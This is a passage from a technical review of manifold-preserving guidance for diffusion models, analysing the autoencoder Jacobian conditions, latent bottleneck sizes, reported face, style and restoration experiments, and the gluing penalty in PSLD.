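Among all matrices that satisfy $J_EJ_D=I$, the Moore–Penrose inverse $J_D^{+}$ is the only one that ignores every change perpendicular to the manifold. If $J_E=J_D^{+}$, the update becomes $J_D(J_D^\top J_D)^{-1}J_D^\top g$, which is the orthogonal projection of $g$ onto the tangent space. MPGD-AE would then remove the off-manifold component of the reward gradient and leave the rest unchanged. In the example, the Moore–Penrose inverse is $(1\ \ 0)$, which gives the correct update, $(1,0)$.

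Any other encoder that satisfies $J_EJ_D=I$ has a Jacobian of the form $J_D^{+}+W$, where $WJ_D=0$. Writing $P$ for the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space, the update is

$$J_E^\top J_D^\top g = Pg + W^\top J_D^\top g$$

The last term is the error. It is perpendicular to the manifold, so the update's component along the manifold is always correct, and its size depends on the encoder. In the example, the correct component is $(1,0)$ and the error is $(0,2)$.

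### Can training supply the missing condition?

He and colleagues call the encoder and decoder of a perfect autoencoder a "pseudoinverse pair". They take the term from *Maximum Likelihood Training of Autoencoders* (Sorrenson, Rousselot and colleagues, 2023), where it means only that $E(D(z))=z$ for every latent $z$. Sorrenson and colleagues point out that this definition leaves the encoder unconstrained outside the decoder's range. They add in an appendix that it does not make the encoder's Jacobian the Moore–Penrose inverse of the decoder's.

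They also give a sufficient condition. If the encoder and decoder are optimal for squared reconstruction error, then $D(E(x))$ is the orthogonal projection of $x$ onto the decoder's range. The reconstruction error is perpendicular to the range at that point, and differentiating this relation gives $J_E=J_D^{+}$. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct images might therefore come close to meeting the condition even if training doesn't explicitly enforce it.

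Training on images that lie exactly on the manifold can't achieve this, though. In the counterexample, the encoders $(1\ \ 2)$ and $(1\ \ 0)$ both reconstruct every point on the horizontal axis perfectly, so the training loss is zero for both. Now suppose the training points also scatter vertically with variance $s^2$, independently of their horizontal position. An encoder $x_1+bx_2$ with the same decoder then has an expected squared error of $(1+b^2)s^2$, which is lowest at $b=0$. So the encoder learns to ignore off-manifold changes only if the training images contain some, and the penalty for responding to those changes is small when the scatter is small.

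Image autoencoders usually minimize more than squared error. *SlotDiT* (2026) trains a decoder for one of its baselines with a reconstruction loss, a perceptual loss that compares images through another network's features, and an adversarial loss from a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. With these combined losses, the best reconstruction need not be the decodable image nearest in pixel distance, so the derivation of $J_E=J_D^{+}$ no longer applies.

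An autoencoder can be trained for the condition directly. Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (*Isometric Autoencoders*, 2020) penalize the decoder for stretching distances and the encoder when $J_EJ_E^\top$ departs from the identity. They prove that if $J_D^\top J_D=I$, $J_EJ_E^\top=I$ and $J_EJ_D=I$, then $J_E=J_D^{+}=J_D^\top$. The counterexample satisfies the first and last equations, but its $J_EJ_E^\top$ is 5, so its encoder would be penalized.

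Ordinary training leaves the decoder heavily distorted, even on simple shapes. Gropp and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from three surfaces in three-dimensional space, including a rolled-up sheet, and measured how much the decoder stretched short lengths in different places. With the average stretch scaled to 1, the standard deviation was 0.02 to 0.07 for their method and 1.29 to 1.85 for a plain autoencoder. These surfaces are far simpler than photographs, but the results show that an autoencoder can have low reconstruction error without satisfying $J_E=J_D^\top$.

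### Results that follow from the decoder alone

Proposition 3 covers MPGD-Z, which updates the encoded latent and decodes the result. The proof by He and colleagues uses $J_D=J_E^\top$ and attributes it to Lemma 4, but that lemma makes a weaker claim. The equality is unnecessary, because the updated latent is still a list of $k$ numbers and a perfect decoder turns every such list into an image on $M$. The conclusion therefore holds however badly the encoder behaves off the manifold, and it would hold for a curved manifold too.

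The same argument (Proposition 4) applies to MPGD-LDM, which guides a latent diffusion model. Guidance and denoising both produce lists of $k$ numbers, so the final latent $z_0$ is also a list of $k$ numbers, and $D(z_0)$ lies on $M$.

The argument is valid, but it does not use any property of the diffusion network or the reward. It would apply equally if the program replaced $z_0$ with random numbers or took a guidance step a thousand times too large, because its conclusion rests entirely on the assumption that every latent decodes to a realistic image.

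Training does not establish that assumption, because a reconstruction loss tests the decoder only on the latents of training images. How it decodes other latents depends on how the network happens to generalize. According to Gropp and colleagues, one of the two ways autoencoders generalize badly is that the learned manifold can have "extraneous parts that are far from the data". This can matter even for latents from an unguided diffusion model. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes a decoder trained with noise added to the latents so that it could handle what the diffusion model produces.

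For some sets of images, a perfect autoencoder can't exist. Photographs of a mug on a turntable are one example. One number, the angle, describes each photograph, and a full turn returns to the first photograph, so the photographs form a closed loop. A perfect autoencoder with a one-number latent would have to match this loop continuously, point for point, with an infinite line. That is impossible, because removing one point cuts a line in two but leaves a loop in one piece.

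With two numbers in the latent, the autoencoder can place the photographs around a circle in the plane and reconstruct each of them exactly. But a continuous decoder that reconstructs the whole loop can't map every latent inside the circle back onto the loop, so some of these latents decode to images that are not among the photographs. A guidance step that cuts across the circle could end at one of these images. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct every real image exactly and still produce unrealistic ones from other latents.

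*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* combines these results to claim that its Stable Diffusion samples, which are guided away from violent or sexual content, are guaranteed to lie on the noisy manifold with high probability. This guarantee has two possible readings in latent space. If every latent counts as being on the manifold, as Proposition 4 assumes, then $k=d$, the shell's radius $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)(d-k)}$ is zero, and every possible latent satisfies the guarantee. If the latents of real images instead form a thinner set within latent space, Theorem 1 requires a gradient that runs along that set, which the decoder does not provide. The decoder limits which pixel changes are possible, but it doesn't stop the latent from moving away from those of real images.

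### Curvature, step size and probability

The image manifold is almost certainly curved, since averages of photographs rarely look like photographs. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1 in a two-pixel space, and a noisy image is equally compatible with every point on one half of it. The ideal clean estimate is the average of those points, which lies about 0.64 from the centre, well inside the circle. Theorem 2 concerns gradients at points on the manifold, so even with the Moore–Penrose condition it wouldn't apply to this estimate. Clean estimates get closer to the manifold late in sampling, when fewer images remain possible.

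Guidance that starts on the circle also leaves it, even if its direction is perfectly tangent. A tangent step of length $h$ from a circle of radius $r$ ends at a distance from the circle of

$$\sqrt{r^2+h^2}-r\;\approx\;\frac{h^2}{2r}$$

With $r=1$, a step of 0.1 misses the manifold by 0.005 and a step of 1 misses it by 0.41. Ten steps of 0.1, each at right angles to the line from the centre, miss by about 0.05 in total. Small steps therefore miss the manifold by less than one large step of the same total length, and a sharply curved manifold requires smaller steps.

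MPGD-AE is exposed to this error because it adds its update directly to the pixels. MPGD-LDM avoids it because its final image always comes out of the decoder. MPGD-Z also avoids it when used without its correction for round-trip error. For these two methods, a long step is a problem because it can reach latents unlike any the decoder was trained on.

He et al. acknowledge that step size is a problem. They guided a face model towards "a headshot of a person wearing red lipstick" using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. When they repeated the guidance 7 or 15 times at a given noise level, adding noise back in between, unnatural artifacts began to appear in the background. They suggest that, unless each step is infinitesimally small, repeating the steps endlessly could move the image far from the data distribution.

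Even if a method kept an image exactly on a known manifold, the image could still be improbable. Gropp and colleagues divide data modelling into finding the manifold and finding how the data are distributed along it. MPGD's theorems concern only the manifold, but guidance should also weigh the reward against the probability of each image.

For instance, suppose brightness varies along the manifold and follows a Gaussian distribution. An image ten standard deviations brighter than average lies on the manifold, but its probability density is $e^{-50}$ times that of an average image. A tangent projection would not prevent a step to such an image. The overshoot that Dandapanthula and Boffi derived is this kind of error. Preventing it depends on the diffusion network, which learns the distribution, and on the guidance strength.

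### How tight is the bottleneck?

How much an autoencoder could ideally filter out depends on how much smaller the latent is than the image. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers, or channels, at each position, so its latent for this image is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. A random pattern of pixel changes, projected orthogonally onto 16,384 directions, would keep about 2 percent of its squared length on average.

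That would be a strong filter against random static, but an optimizer can still combine as many as 16,384 independent directions at every image.

A tight bottleneck also discards real detail, so developers have widened it. *Emu* (2023) reports that reconstructions with four channels often lost detail. Using 16 channels raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, from 28.64 to 34.00 decibels, reducing the squared error by a factor of about 3.4. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, found the same pattern at a fixed shrinking factor of 8. PSNR rose from 25.12 decibels with four channels to 26.40 with eight and 28.62 with 16.

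Some newer autoencoders shrink the image more but store many more channels. *SlotDiT* uses VA-VAE, which shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and has 32 channels. Representation autoencoders have far more channels. They take a network trained to recognize what is in images, such as DINOv2, use its internal features as the latent, and train a decoder to turn those features back into pixels. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses a version of DINOv2 that produces 256 patches of 768 numbers each. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) uses a larger, fine-tuned version with 1,024 numbers at each of 16 by 16 positions.

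| Autoencoder | Latent | Numbers in the latent | Relative to a 256 by 256 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 4 channels | 32 × 32 × 4 | 4,096 | 2.1% |
| VA-VAE, 32 channels | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 4.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 16 channels | 32 × 32 × 16 | 16,384 | 8.3% |
| DINOv2, base size | 16 × 16 × 768 | 196,608 | 100% |
| DINOv2, large, fine-tuned | 16 × 16 × 1,024 | 262,144 | 133% |

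The two parts of the perfect-autoencoder assumption conflict here. A wider latent brings the round-trip error on real images closer to zero, but it also lets the decoder produce more kinds of change. In the extreme case, an autoencoder that copies every pixel has no round-trip error but also filters nothing out.

The last two rows of the table reach or pass that extreme, at least by count. When the latent has as many numbers as the image, $J_EJ_D=I$ makes $J_D$ an invertible square matrix, so the orthogonal projection onto its columns leaves every gradient unchanged. If it has more, $J_EJ_D=I$ is impossible because the image has too few numbers to distinguish every latent change. A real decoder may respond strongly to only some latent changes, so it could still weaken certain patterns in the reward gradient, but the theorems no longer give a reason to expect this.

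Representation autoencoders are poorly suited to MPGD-AE for another reason. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* freezes the encoder while training the decoder, so training does not push the encoder's Jacobian towards $J_D^{+}$. If the encoder is a recognition network, the MPGD-AE update could include the same sort of adversarial patterns that the autoencoder was supposed to remove.

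Diffusion models still generate realistic images in these large latent spaces. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* reports an FID of 1.51 at 256 by 256 pixels without guidance, which means the generated images were statistically very close to real ones. With a latent this large, a narrow bottleneck is unlikely to explain this realism. More plausibly, the diffusion model has learned which latents are probable, and strong reward guidance can override what it has learned.

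An autoencoder whose latent is much smaller than the image can still reconstruct more than everyday photographs. *ReFlowSET* (2026), which presents a method for turning satellite radar images into optical ones, compares how well several pretrained autoencoders reconstruct both kinds of image. FLUX.2's autoencoder had the highest PSNR in six of eight combinations of dataset and image type. On optical satellite images, its PSNR averaged 7.49 decibels higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1's, which corresponds to a squared error about 5.6 times smaller. *ReFlowSET* uses the same frozen autoencoder for the radar images, which look little like ordinary photographs.

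Round-trip tests like this one can also understate what a decoder can produce. *ReFlowSET* notes that round-trip accuracy is not a theoretical upper limit over arbitrary latents, so another latent might decode to an image closer to the target than the reconstruction is. These tests cover only the latents that the encoder produces, whereas reward guidance can move to any latent that raises the score.

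## Did autoencoder projection improve realism when it was measured?

He and colleagues released their experiments in 2023 and published them in 2024. They used pixel-space models of faces and everyday objects, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, all of which are now old. Their clearest test of the autoencoder was on faces, where projection brought the images closer to real photographs but also lowered the reward.

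### Guiding faces

In the experiment, He and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, to generate 1,000 faces in 50 steps each, guiding them to resemble reference photographs. The guidance loss, here called the face loss, was the distance between a face-recognition network's features for the generated face and for the reference. They measured realism with the kernel Inception distance (KID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using features from an image-recognition network. Lower values are better for both the face loss and KID.

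| Method | Autoencoder | KID | Face loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | no | 0.0442 | 1.3914 |
| LGD-MC | no | 0.0448 | 0.6783 |
| MPGD-Z | yes | 0.0445 | 0.5791 |
| FreeDoM | no | 0.0452 | 0.5690 |
| MPGD-AE | yes | 0.0467 | 0.5309 |
| MPGD without projection | no | 0.0473 | 0.5163 |

LGD-MC is a version of ordinary guidance that averages the loss over several noisy copies of the clean estimate.

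Unprojected MPGD raised KID by 0.0031 over unguided sampling. MPGD-AE removed about a fifth of that increase, and MPGD-Z removed about nine tenths. Their reductions in face loss were smaller than unprojected MPGD's, by 1.7 percent for MPGD-AE and 7.2 percent for MPGD-Z. The trade-off looks good, particularly for MPGD-Z.

The differences in KID are small, though. Even the worst guided score is only 7 percent above the unguided one, and He and colleagues give a single number for each method, with no error bars or repeated runs. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) repeated each of its experiments with five random seeds, and its FID scores had standard deviations of up to 1.4 percent of the mean. That figure doesn't apply directly to He and colleagues' results, because the two papers used different measures and models. But the gap between MPGD-AE and unprojected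 MPGD is only 1.3 percent, which could easily be chance. The gap for MPGD-Z is 6 percent, which is harder to dismiss.

### A better direction or a weaker push?

He and colleagues used a guidance weight of 0.015 for all three MPGD variants, but the same weight can produce updates of different sizes. Removing part of a gradient shortens it, and the size of an MPGD-Z step depends on the decoder's scale. The variants with lower KID also had higher face loss, so projection may have improved the direction of the update or merely weakened it. Weaker guidance should leave the images closer to the unguided ones, which had the best KID.

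FreeDoM and LGD-MC, the two older methods in the table, add no autoencoder, so they give a rough idea of how much realism could improve from weaker guidance alone. Linear interpolation between unprojected MPGD and FreeDoM gives a KID of 0.0467 at MPGD-AE's face loss, the same as MPGD-AE's measured KID. Interpolation between FreeDoM and LGD-MC gives 0.0452 at MPGD-Z's face loss, compared with MPGD-Z's measured 0.0445. These lines join different methods, so they are only a stand-in for a real trade-off curve. On this rough comparison, MPGD-AE gains nothing from its autoencoder, and MPGD-Z may gain a little.

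A proper test would run each variant at several guidance weights, plot KID against face loss, and compare the variants at equal face loss. Suppose unprojected MPGD were run at a lower weight, so that its face loss rose to 0.579. If its KID then fell to about 0.0445, the autoencoder would improve realism no more than weaker guidance does. If its KID stayed near 0.046, projection would have given the update a better direction. He and colleagues report only one weight per variant for this task.

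Lee and Lee ran such a sweep on their bird task, but to compare prediction targets, not autoencoders. They varied the strength of DPS (diffusion posterior sampling, the standard form of training-free guidance), LGD and FreeDoM, and tracked how each model's distance from real bird photographs changed. JiT-H, the pixel-space model that predicts the clean image, had the lowest distances under all three methods, so its advantage did not depend on one choice of strength.

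Even a comparison at equal face loss could be biased against the autoencoder. He and colleagues describe only one face-recognition network, so the face loss in the table appears to come from the same network that guided the images. Unprojected MPGD may owe part of its low loss to adversarial static that affects this network without making the face more like the reference. An autoencoder that removed the static would raise the face loss without changing the resemblance. Comparing the variants at equal scores from a second face-recognition network would largely avoid this problem.

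He and colleagues also observed that guided faces kept the overall geometry of the unguided ones and changed only in features relevant to the reference. They take this as a sign that the guidance moves along the manifold. But a small push in any direction would also preserve the geometry, and the observation applies to their methods generally, including the one without an autoencoder.

### Does the update run along the manifold?

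He et al. tested more directly whether the autoencoder keeps guidance on the manifold. At each step they scaled the guidance gradient and the score to unit length and computed their inner product. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and can be computed from the diffusion network's noise prediction. The inner product is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular, and a value far from zero means that guidance is moving the image towards more probable or less probable regions.

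The inner products were far from zero early in sampling for DPS and moderately far from zero near the end for unprojected MPGD. They stayed close to zero when MPGD-AE projected every step from the halfway point ($t=0.5$) to the finished image ($t=0$).

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score is a single direction and an enormous number of directions are perpendicular to the image manifold. If the manifold is flat, the off-manifold part of the score points opposite to the image's random noise. For a 256 by 256 colour image, a guidance gradient made entirely of off-manifold static unrelated to that noise would typically have an inner product of about 0.002 with the score. A large inner product therefore suggests a problem, but a small one doesn't show that the update runs along the manifold.

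A zero inner product doesn't guarantee that the guided images keep the right distribution either. Esmati and colleagues prove that adding a guidance field $g$ to a sampler leaves the density $p_t$ unchanged only if

$$\nabla\cdot g+g^\top\nabla\log p_t=0$$

The first term is the divergence, which is negative wherever guidance draws nearby samples together. The second is the inner product before scaling. Suppose noisy images are equally probable everywhere on a circle, and guidance moves each of them along it towards the same point. The images pile up there, but the inner product is zero everywhere, so the test cannot detect this kind of crowding. A nonzero sum of the two terms is not a fault in itself, because guidance is supposed to change the distribution to some extent.

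The projection in this test also differs from the one used for the image results, which was applied only from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.3$. He et al. report no matching KID for full projection, the setting with near-zero inner products. The face experiment may therefore understate what full projection can achieve, or full projection may lower the reward further.

### Restoring damaged images

Image restoration gives a better check on the reward, because an evaluator can compare the result with the original photograph, which the guidance never used. The program receives a shrunken or blurred copy of that photograph. The guidance loss measures how much the generated image differs from this copy after being shrunk or blurred in the same way.

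To test super-resolution, He and colleagues shrank 1,000 face photographs from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, added noise, and restored them in 20, 50 or 100 steps. They measured realism with KID and closeness to the original with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features and is lower when the images are more similar. All three MPGD variants beat DPS, LGD-MC and an older manifold-based method called MCG on both measures and on speed. He and colleagues also report that projection improved KID "by a large margin", though they show the values only in a plot. As in the face experiment, the three variants shared one guidance weight at each number of steps, so the same doubt applies. The small numbers of steps may also have favoured MPGD, since earlier methods often need many.

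Realistic detail was not always correct. In a separate super-resolution test, He and colleagues compared MPGD-Z with DDNM, a restoration method with direct access to the exact degradation process. At 100 steps, DDNM had a PSNR of 29.47 decibels and MPGD-Z had 24.97, which means MPGD-Z's squared error was about 2.8 times as large. DDNM's images had circular patterns and looked too smooth, while MPGD-Z's looked more realistic but contained more invented detail. PSNR exaggerates DDNM's advantage because blurring uncertain details reduces the average error. Still, the small image has only a sixteenth as many pixels as the large one, so many different images could fit the guidance loss and look like photographs but differ from the original.

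*Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (Zirvi, Tolooshams and Anandkumar, 2024) tested MPGD-AE on 100 face photographs. Compared with DPS, which has no autoencoder, MPGD-AE had better LPIPS on super-resolution (0.168 against 0.191) and on removing motion blur (0.120 against 0.132). Its LPIPS was worse on removing Gaussian blur and on filling in missing regions, and its PSNR was lower on all five tasks.

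On 100 images from ImageNet, a much more varied collection, MPGD-AE did far worse. When Zirvi and colleagues hid 70 percent of the pixels at random, its LPIPS was 0.554, compared with 0.256 for DPS, and its PSNR was more than 8 decibels lower. They say that MPGD depends heavily on how much the autoencoder can express. That could explain the poor results on varied images, but so could a badly chosen guidance weight. Their comparison does not include MPGD without projection, so it doesn't show whether the autoencoder was the cause.

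### Style guidance in Stable Diffusion

For latent diffusion, He and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion towards the style of a painting while it followed a text prompt. They used 1,000 random pairs of paintings and prompts, with 100 steps per image. The style loss compares Gram matrices of features from CLIP's image encoder. A higher CLIP score means the image matches the prompt better.

| Method | Style loss | CLIP score |
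|---|---|---|
| No style guidance | 761.0 | 31.61 |
| FreeDoM | 498.8 | 30.14 |
| MPGD-LDM | 441.0 | 26.61 |
| LGD-MC | 404.0 | 21.16 |

He et al. describe MPGD-LDM as the "sweet spot" between style and prompt. In the table, methods with lower style loss match the prompt less well, so the choice depends on which matters more to the user. The experiment doesn't test whether an autoencoder makes images realistic, because all the guided methods send the reward gradient through the same decoder and neither column measures realism.

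The methods also used different scales for classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. MPGD-LDM used 7.5 and the others used 5.0. At 5.0, MPGD-LDM had a style loss of 459.8 and a CLIP score of 27.08, which would leave it in the same place in the table.

In a user study, He and colleagues generated 100 images with each method and asked paid online workers, whose judgments played no part in the guidance, to compare them. Workers preferred MPGD-LDM to FreeDoM overall by 49 percent to 45, with the rest calling it a draw, and preferred it to LGD-MC by 53 percent to 43. If each comparison involved about 100 judgments, the first gap is well within chance and the second is only slightly larger than chance would typically produce.

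The workers' style preferences only partly matched the style loss. MPGD-LDM's loss was 58 points lower than FreeDoM's, but the workers were almost evenly split, with 47 percent preferring MPGD-LDM's style and 45 percent preferring FreeDoM's. LGD-MC's loss was only 37 points lower than MPGD-LDM's, but the workers preferred LGD-MC's style by 64 percent to 27. So at least one large improvement in the loss brought little improvement that people could see. Reward exploitation would produce this result, but so would a style loss that tracks human judgment poorly, even without any exploitation.

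### Tests with other rewards

Shen and colleagues tested MPGD-Z on faces with three other kinds of target: a map of facial regions, a sketch and a text description. They used 1,000 targets of each kind and 100 sampling steps. They compared it with FreeDoM and with their own method, which modifies FreeDoM by averaging the gradient over randomly altered copies of the image and adjusting the step size to the gradient. In the table, distance measures how far the images are from the target, and lower is better throughout.

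| Target and measure | MPGD-Z | FreeDoM | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, distance | 1976.0 | 1657.0 | 1575.7 |
| Regions, FID | 39.81 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch, distance | 37.23 | 34.21 | 30.41 |
| Sketch, FID | 54.18 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text, distance | 10.78 | 11.17 | 10.72 |
| Text, FID | 42.45 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The weaker-push explanation matters less here, because no method in the table gains realism by giving up reward. MPGD-Z was worse than FreeDoM on both measures for regions and sketches, and better on both for text. Shen and colleagues' method was best in all six comparisons, without an autoencoder. Their results suggest that smoothing the reward gradient can improve realism at least as much as filtering it through an autoencoder, although they tuned and tested their own method and changed two things at once.

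They also guided an ImageNet model with text prompts, using one version of CLIP for guidance and a larger one for scoring to reduce the effect of adversarial images. FreeDoM scored 25.9, MPGD-Z 25.1 and their own method 27.7 (higher is better). In the sample images, MPGD tended to leave out parts of the prompt, while FreeDoM sometimes produced badly shaped objects. They attribute the bad shapes to adversarial gradients. MPGD could have produced better shapes because its autoencoder removed such gradients, but weaker guidance could explain both the better shapes and the missing parts of the prompt.

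MPGD-Z differs from FreeDoM in using the shortcut as well as the autoencoder, and the shortcut can do harm by itself. Shen and colleagues report that the shortcut prevented MPGD without projection from performing well on human motion, where they had no autoencoder to add. To isolate the autoencoder's effect on a new task, someone would have to run MPGD with and without it, as He and colleagues did for faces. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zirvi and colleagues include both versions in their image comparisons.

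*TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats existing training-free methods as special cases of one algorithm and tests across 7 diffusion models, 16 tasks and 40 targets. The framework improved performance by 8.5 percent on average, but that figure reflects a search over the whole guidance design, so it does not measure what an autoencoder contributes.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* offers some evidence that guidance through a decoder can work as intended. The sampler uses the latent version of MPGD to lower the CLIP similarity between an image and a list of unwanted concepts. Detectors that were not used in the guidance then found less explicit content. The paper reports a minor loss of image quality and a negligible effect on images that needed no correction. The negligible effect is partly a result of the design, because the sampler applies guidance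 only when the similarity passes a threshold. The method always works in Stable Diffusion's latent space, so the paper does not compare it with guidance that bypasses the decoder.

### A control for the weaker push

Zirvi and colleagues tested a different filter, which needs no added autoencoder. They treat the current noisy latent as a matrix, use singular value decomposition to find its main row and column patterns, and keep only the part of the guidance gradient that fits those patterns. Because any such projection can shorten the gradient, they included a useful control in which they projected the gradient onto random patterns.

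They tested this on PSLD, a restoration method for latent diffusion models, by hiding 70 percent of the pixels in face photographs. Without projection, LPIPS was 0.246. Projecting onto random patterns worsened it to 0.299, while projecting onto patterns from the latent improved it to 0.165. The improvement therefore depended on the choice of directions, not just on removing part of the gradient. The same control would be easy to run for an autoencoder, by replacing its projection with a random one that removes the same amount of the gradient.

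PSLD already passes the guidance gradient through a decoder, but this did not prevent artifacts, even though every restored image lay within the decoder's range. With a large step size, artifacts appeared in the latent and stayed there for the rest of sampling, and LPIPS rose to 0.463. Adding the filter brought LPIPS back to 0.165.

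## Which image defects come from the autoencoder itself?

When a restored photograph has artifacts, nobody can blame a fooled preference model, because restoration doesn't use one. With $y$ for the measurement (the degraded copy of the original), $A$ for the degradation and $D$ for the decoder of a latent diffusion model, the guidance loss is

$$L(z)=\|y-A(D(z))\|^2$$

The degradation is a fixed formula, so the loss is low only if the degraded image matches the measurement. Any defects must come from the decoder, the diffusion model, the way the sampler combines them, or information missing from the measurement.

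Missing information can cause blur even when the autoencoder adds none, because blurring uncertain details lowers the average error. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in general, no method can achieve both the lowest error and the highest realism. The most useful comparisons are therefore between methods that share a diffusion model and an autoencoder but use the autoencoder differently.

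### Many latents fit the same measurement

The obvious way to restore an image with a latent diffusion model is ordinary guidance with this loss, sending the gradient back through the decoder and the diffusion network. Song, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Latent Diffusion Models via Hard Data Consistency*, call this Latent-DPS. They found that its images were often noisy or blurry and did not match the measurement well. They suspect that the decoder gives the loss many local minima, where the gradient updates can get stuck.

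Rout, Raoof and colleagues (2023) give another explanation in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models*. Many latents decode to images that fit the measurement, and the guidance gradient may pull towards any of them, while the diffusion model pulls towards one latent, its best guess at the finished image. These two pulls can point in different directions at every step.

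Suppose the measurement is a 512 by 512 photograph shrunk by a factor of 8 in each direction. It has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384. Around any latent, there are therefore at least 4,096 independent directions in which a small change barely changes the measurement loss. Only the diffusion model can determine the latent along those directions.

The decoder adds to the problem when it barely responds to some latent changes. Suppose it multiplies a change in one latent number by 0.01, so changing that number by 1 hardly changes the image. If the measurement contains a random error of 0.01 in the corresponding pixel pattern, the guidance can fit this error exactly by moving the latent number by 1. The diffusion network then receives a latent unlike those it was trained on, and its next prediction may be worse.

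### The two penalties in PSLD

PSLD, the method of Rout and colleagues, adds a term to Latent-DPS that favours some of the fitting latents over others. They began with a round-trip penalty:

$$R(z)=\|z-E(D(z))\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when decoding $z$ and encoding the result returns $z$. In the example above, an encoder that ignores the tiny difference between the two images gives both the same latent, so at least one of the original latents has a positive penalty. The penalty can therefore remove changes that are large in the latent but almost invisible in the image.

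It doesn't make the picture fit the measurement, though. When restoring a photograph with a missing region, Rout and colleagues expected that the round-trip penalty alone could leave a visible break at the region's edge. They replaced it with what they call the gluing term:

$$G(z)=\big\|z-E\big(A^\top y+(I-A^\top A)\,D(z)\big)\big\|^2$$

For a photograph with missing pixels, $A$ selects the known pixels, and $A^\top A$ keeps those pixels and sets the others to zero. The expression inside the encoder is then the decoded image with the known pixels pasted over it. The gluing term is small when pasting them in changes the latent only slightly.

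At each step, the PSLD program does the following:

1. It runs the diffusion network on the noisy latent $z_t$ and computes the clean estimate $z_{0|t}$.
2. It takes an ordinary sampling step to get a first version of $z_{t-1}$.
3. It decodes $z_{0|t}$, computes the measurement loss and moves $z_{t-1}$ against the gradient of that loss with respect to $z_t$.
4. It pastes the measurement into the decoded image, encodes the result and moves $z_{t-1}$ against the gradient of $G(z_{0|t})$.

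With Stable Diffusion, Rout and colleagues used a step size of 1 for the measurement loss and 0.1 for the gluing term. To fill in a missing region, they also paste the known pixels into the final decoded image. This sometimes leaves visible edges, which they remove by encoding and decoding the image once more. The extra pass through the autoencoder smooths the image but also slightly changes the known pixels.

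### What the theory assumes

Rout and colleagues prove that PSLD recovers the original image exactly in a much simplified setting. Images fill a linear subspace, $x=Sw$, where the columns of $S$ are orthonormal. The decoder is $S$, the encoder is $S^\top$, and sampling takes one denoising step. The noiseless measurement $Ax$ determines the image uniquely, which requires $S^\top A^\top AS$ to be positive definite.

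Rout and colleagues point out that the round-trip penalty has no effect in this setting. $E(D(z))=S^\top Sz=z$ for every latent $z$, so $R(z)=0$. Their theorem for the round-trip version therefore holds only if the measurement step has exactly the right size in each direction.

The gluing term behaves differently. Writing $z^*$ for the latent of the original image, it simplifies to

$$G(z)=\big\|S^\top A^\top AS\,(z-z^*)\big\|^2$$

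which is zero only at $z=z^*$. Consider the two-pixel example, where both pixels are equally bright in every realistic image, and suppose the measurement gives the first pixel as 1. The round-trip penalty is zero for $(3,3)$, just as it is for the correct answer $(1,1)$. The gluing term pastes the 1 into $(3,3)$ to make $(1,3)$, which encodes to the latent of $(2,2)$. The latents differ, so the term is positive.

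The theorem for the gluing term holds for any step size on the measurement loss because the proof minimizes $G$ exactly, and that alone finds $z^*$. The result would hold even without the measurement step. The practical program takes only one gradient step on $G$ at a time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The uniqueness assumption also excludes the problem PSLD was meant to solve. If only one image fits the measurement, and each image has one latent, there is no wrong latent for the gradient to pull towards. The assumption fails when a box covers the middle of a face, because many different noses and mouths could fit. Rout and colleagues say their real experiments do not satisfy it.

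### How well PSLD restores faces

The PSLD paper tested its method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on face photographs from the FFHQ collection. The main comparison was with DPS, which used a pixel-space model trained on the same collection.

| Task | FID, PSLD | FID, DPS | LPIPS, PSLD | LPIPS, DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random missing pixels | 21.34 | 33.48 | 0.096 | 0.212 |
| Missing central box | 43.11 | 35.14 | 0.167 | 0.216 |
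| 4× super-resolution | 34.28 | 39.35 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Gaussian blur | 41.53 | 44.05 | 0.221 | 0.257 |

PSLD won seven of the eight comparisons, losing only on FID for the missing box, the task in which the model has to invent the largest connected region. Stable Diffusion is a more powerful model than the one DPS used, so the table doesn't show that the gluing term caused the better results. PSLD also worked at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrank its results to 256 by 256, which would average away some fine noise.

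When PSLD used a latent model trained on the same faces as the DPS model, it still had a better LPIPS than DPS for filling in the missing box (0.158 against 0.214), but a slightly worse one for filling in random missing pixels (0.221 against 0.212).

Rout and colleagues also compared the gluing term with the simple round-trip penalty. Gluing raised PSNR from 29.77 to 30.73 decibels on super-resolution and from 29.21 to 30.10 on Gaussian blur, reducing squared error by roughly 20 percent. They report a similar gain for random missing pixels, but the round-trip scores for that task match the DPS scores elsewhere in the paper, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

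### Two flaws in the decoder's gradient

Raphaeli, Man and Elad (2025) argue in *SILO* that such penalties have limited benefit because the problem starts with differentiating through the decoder. They identify two flaws.

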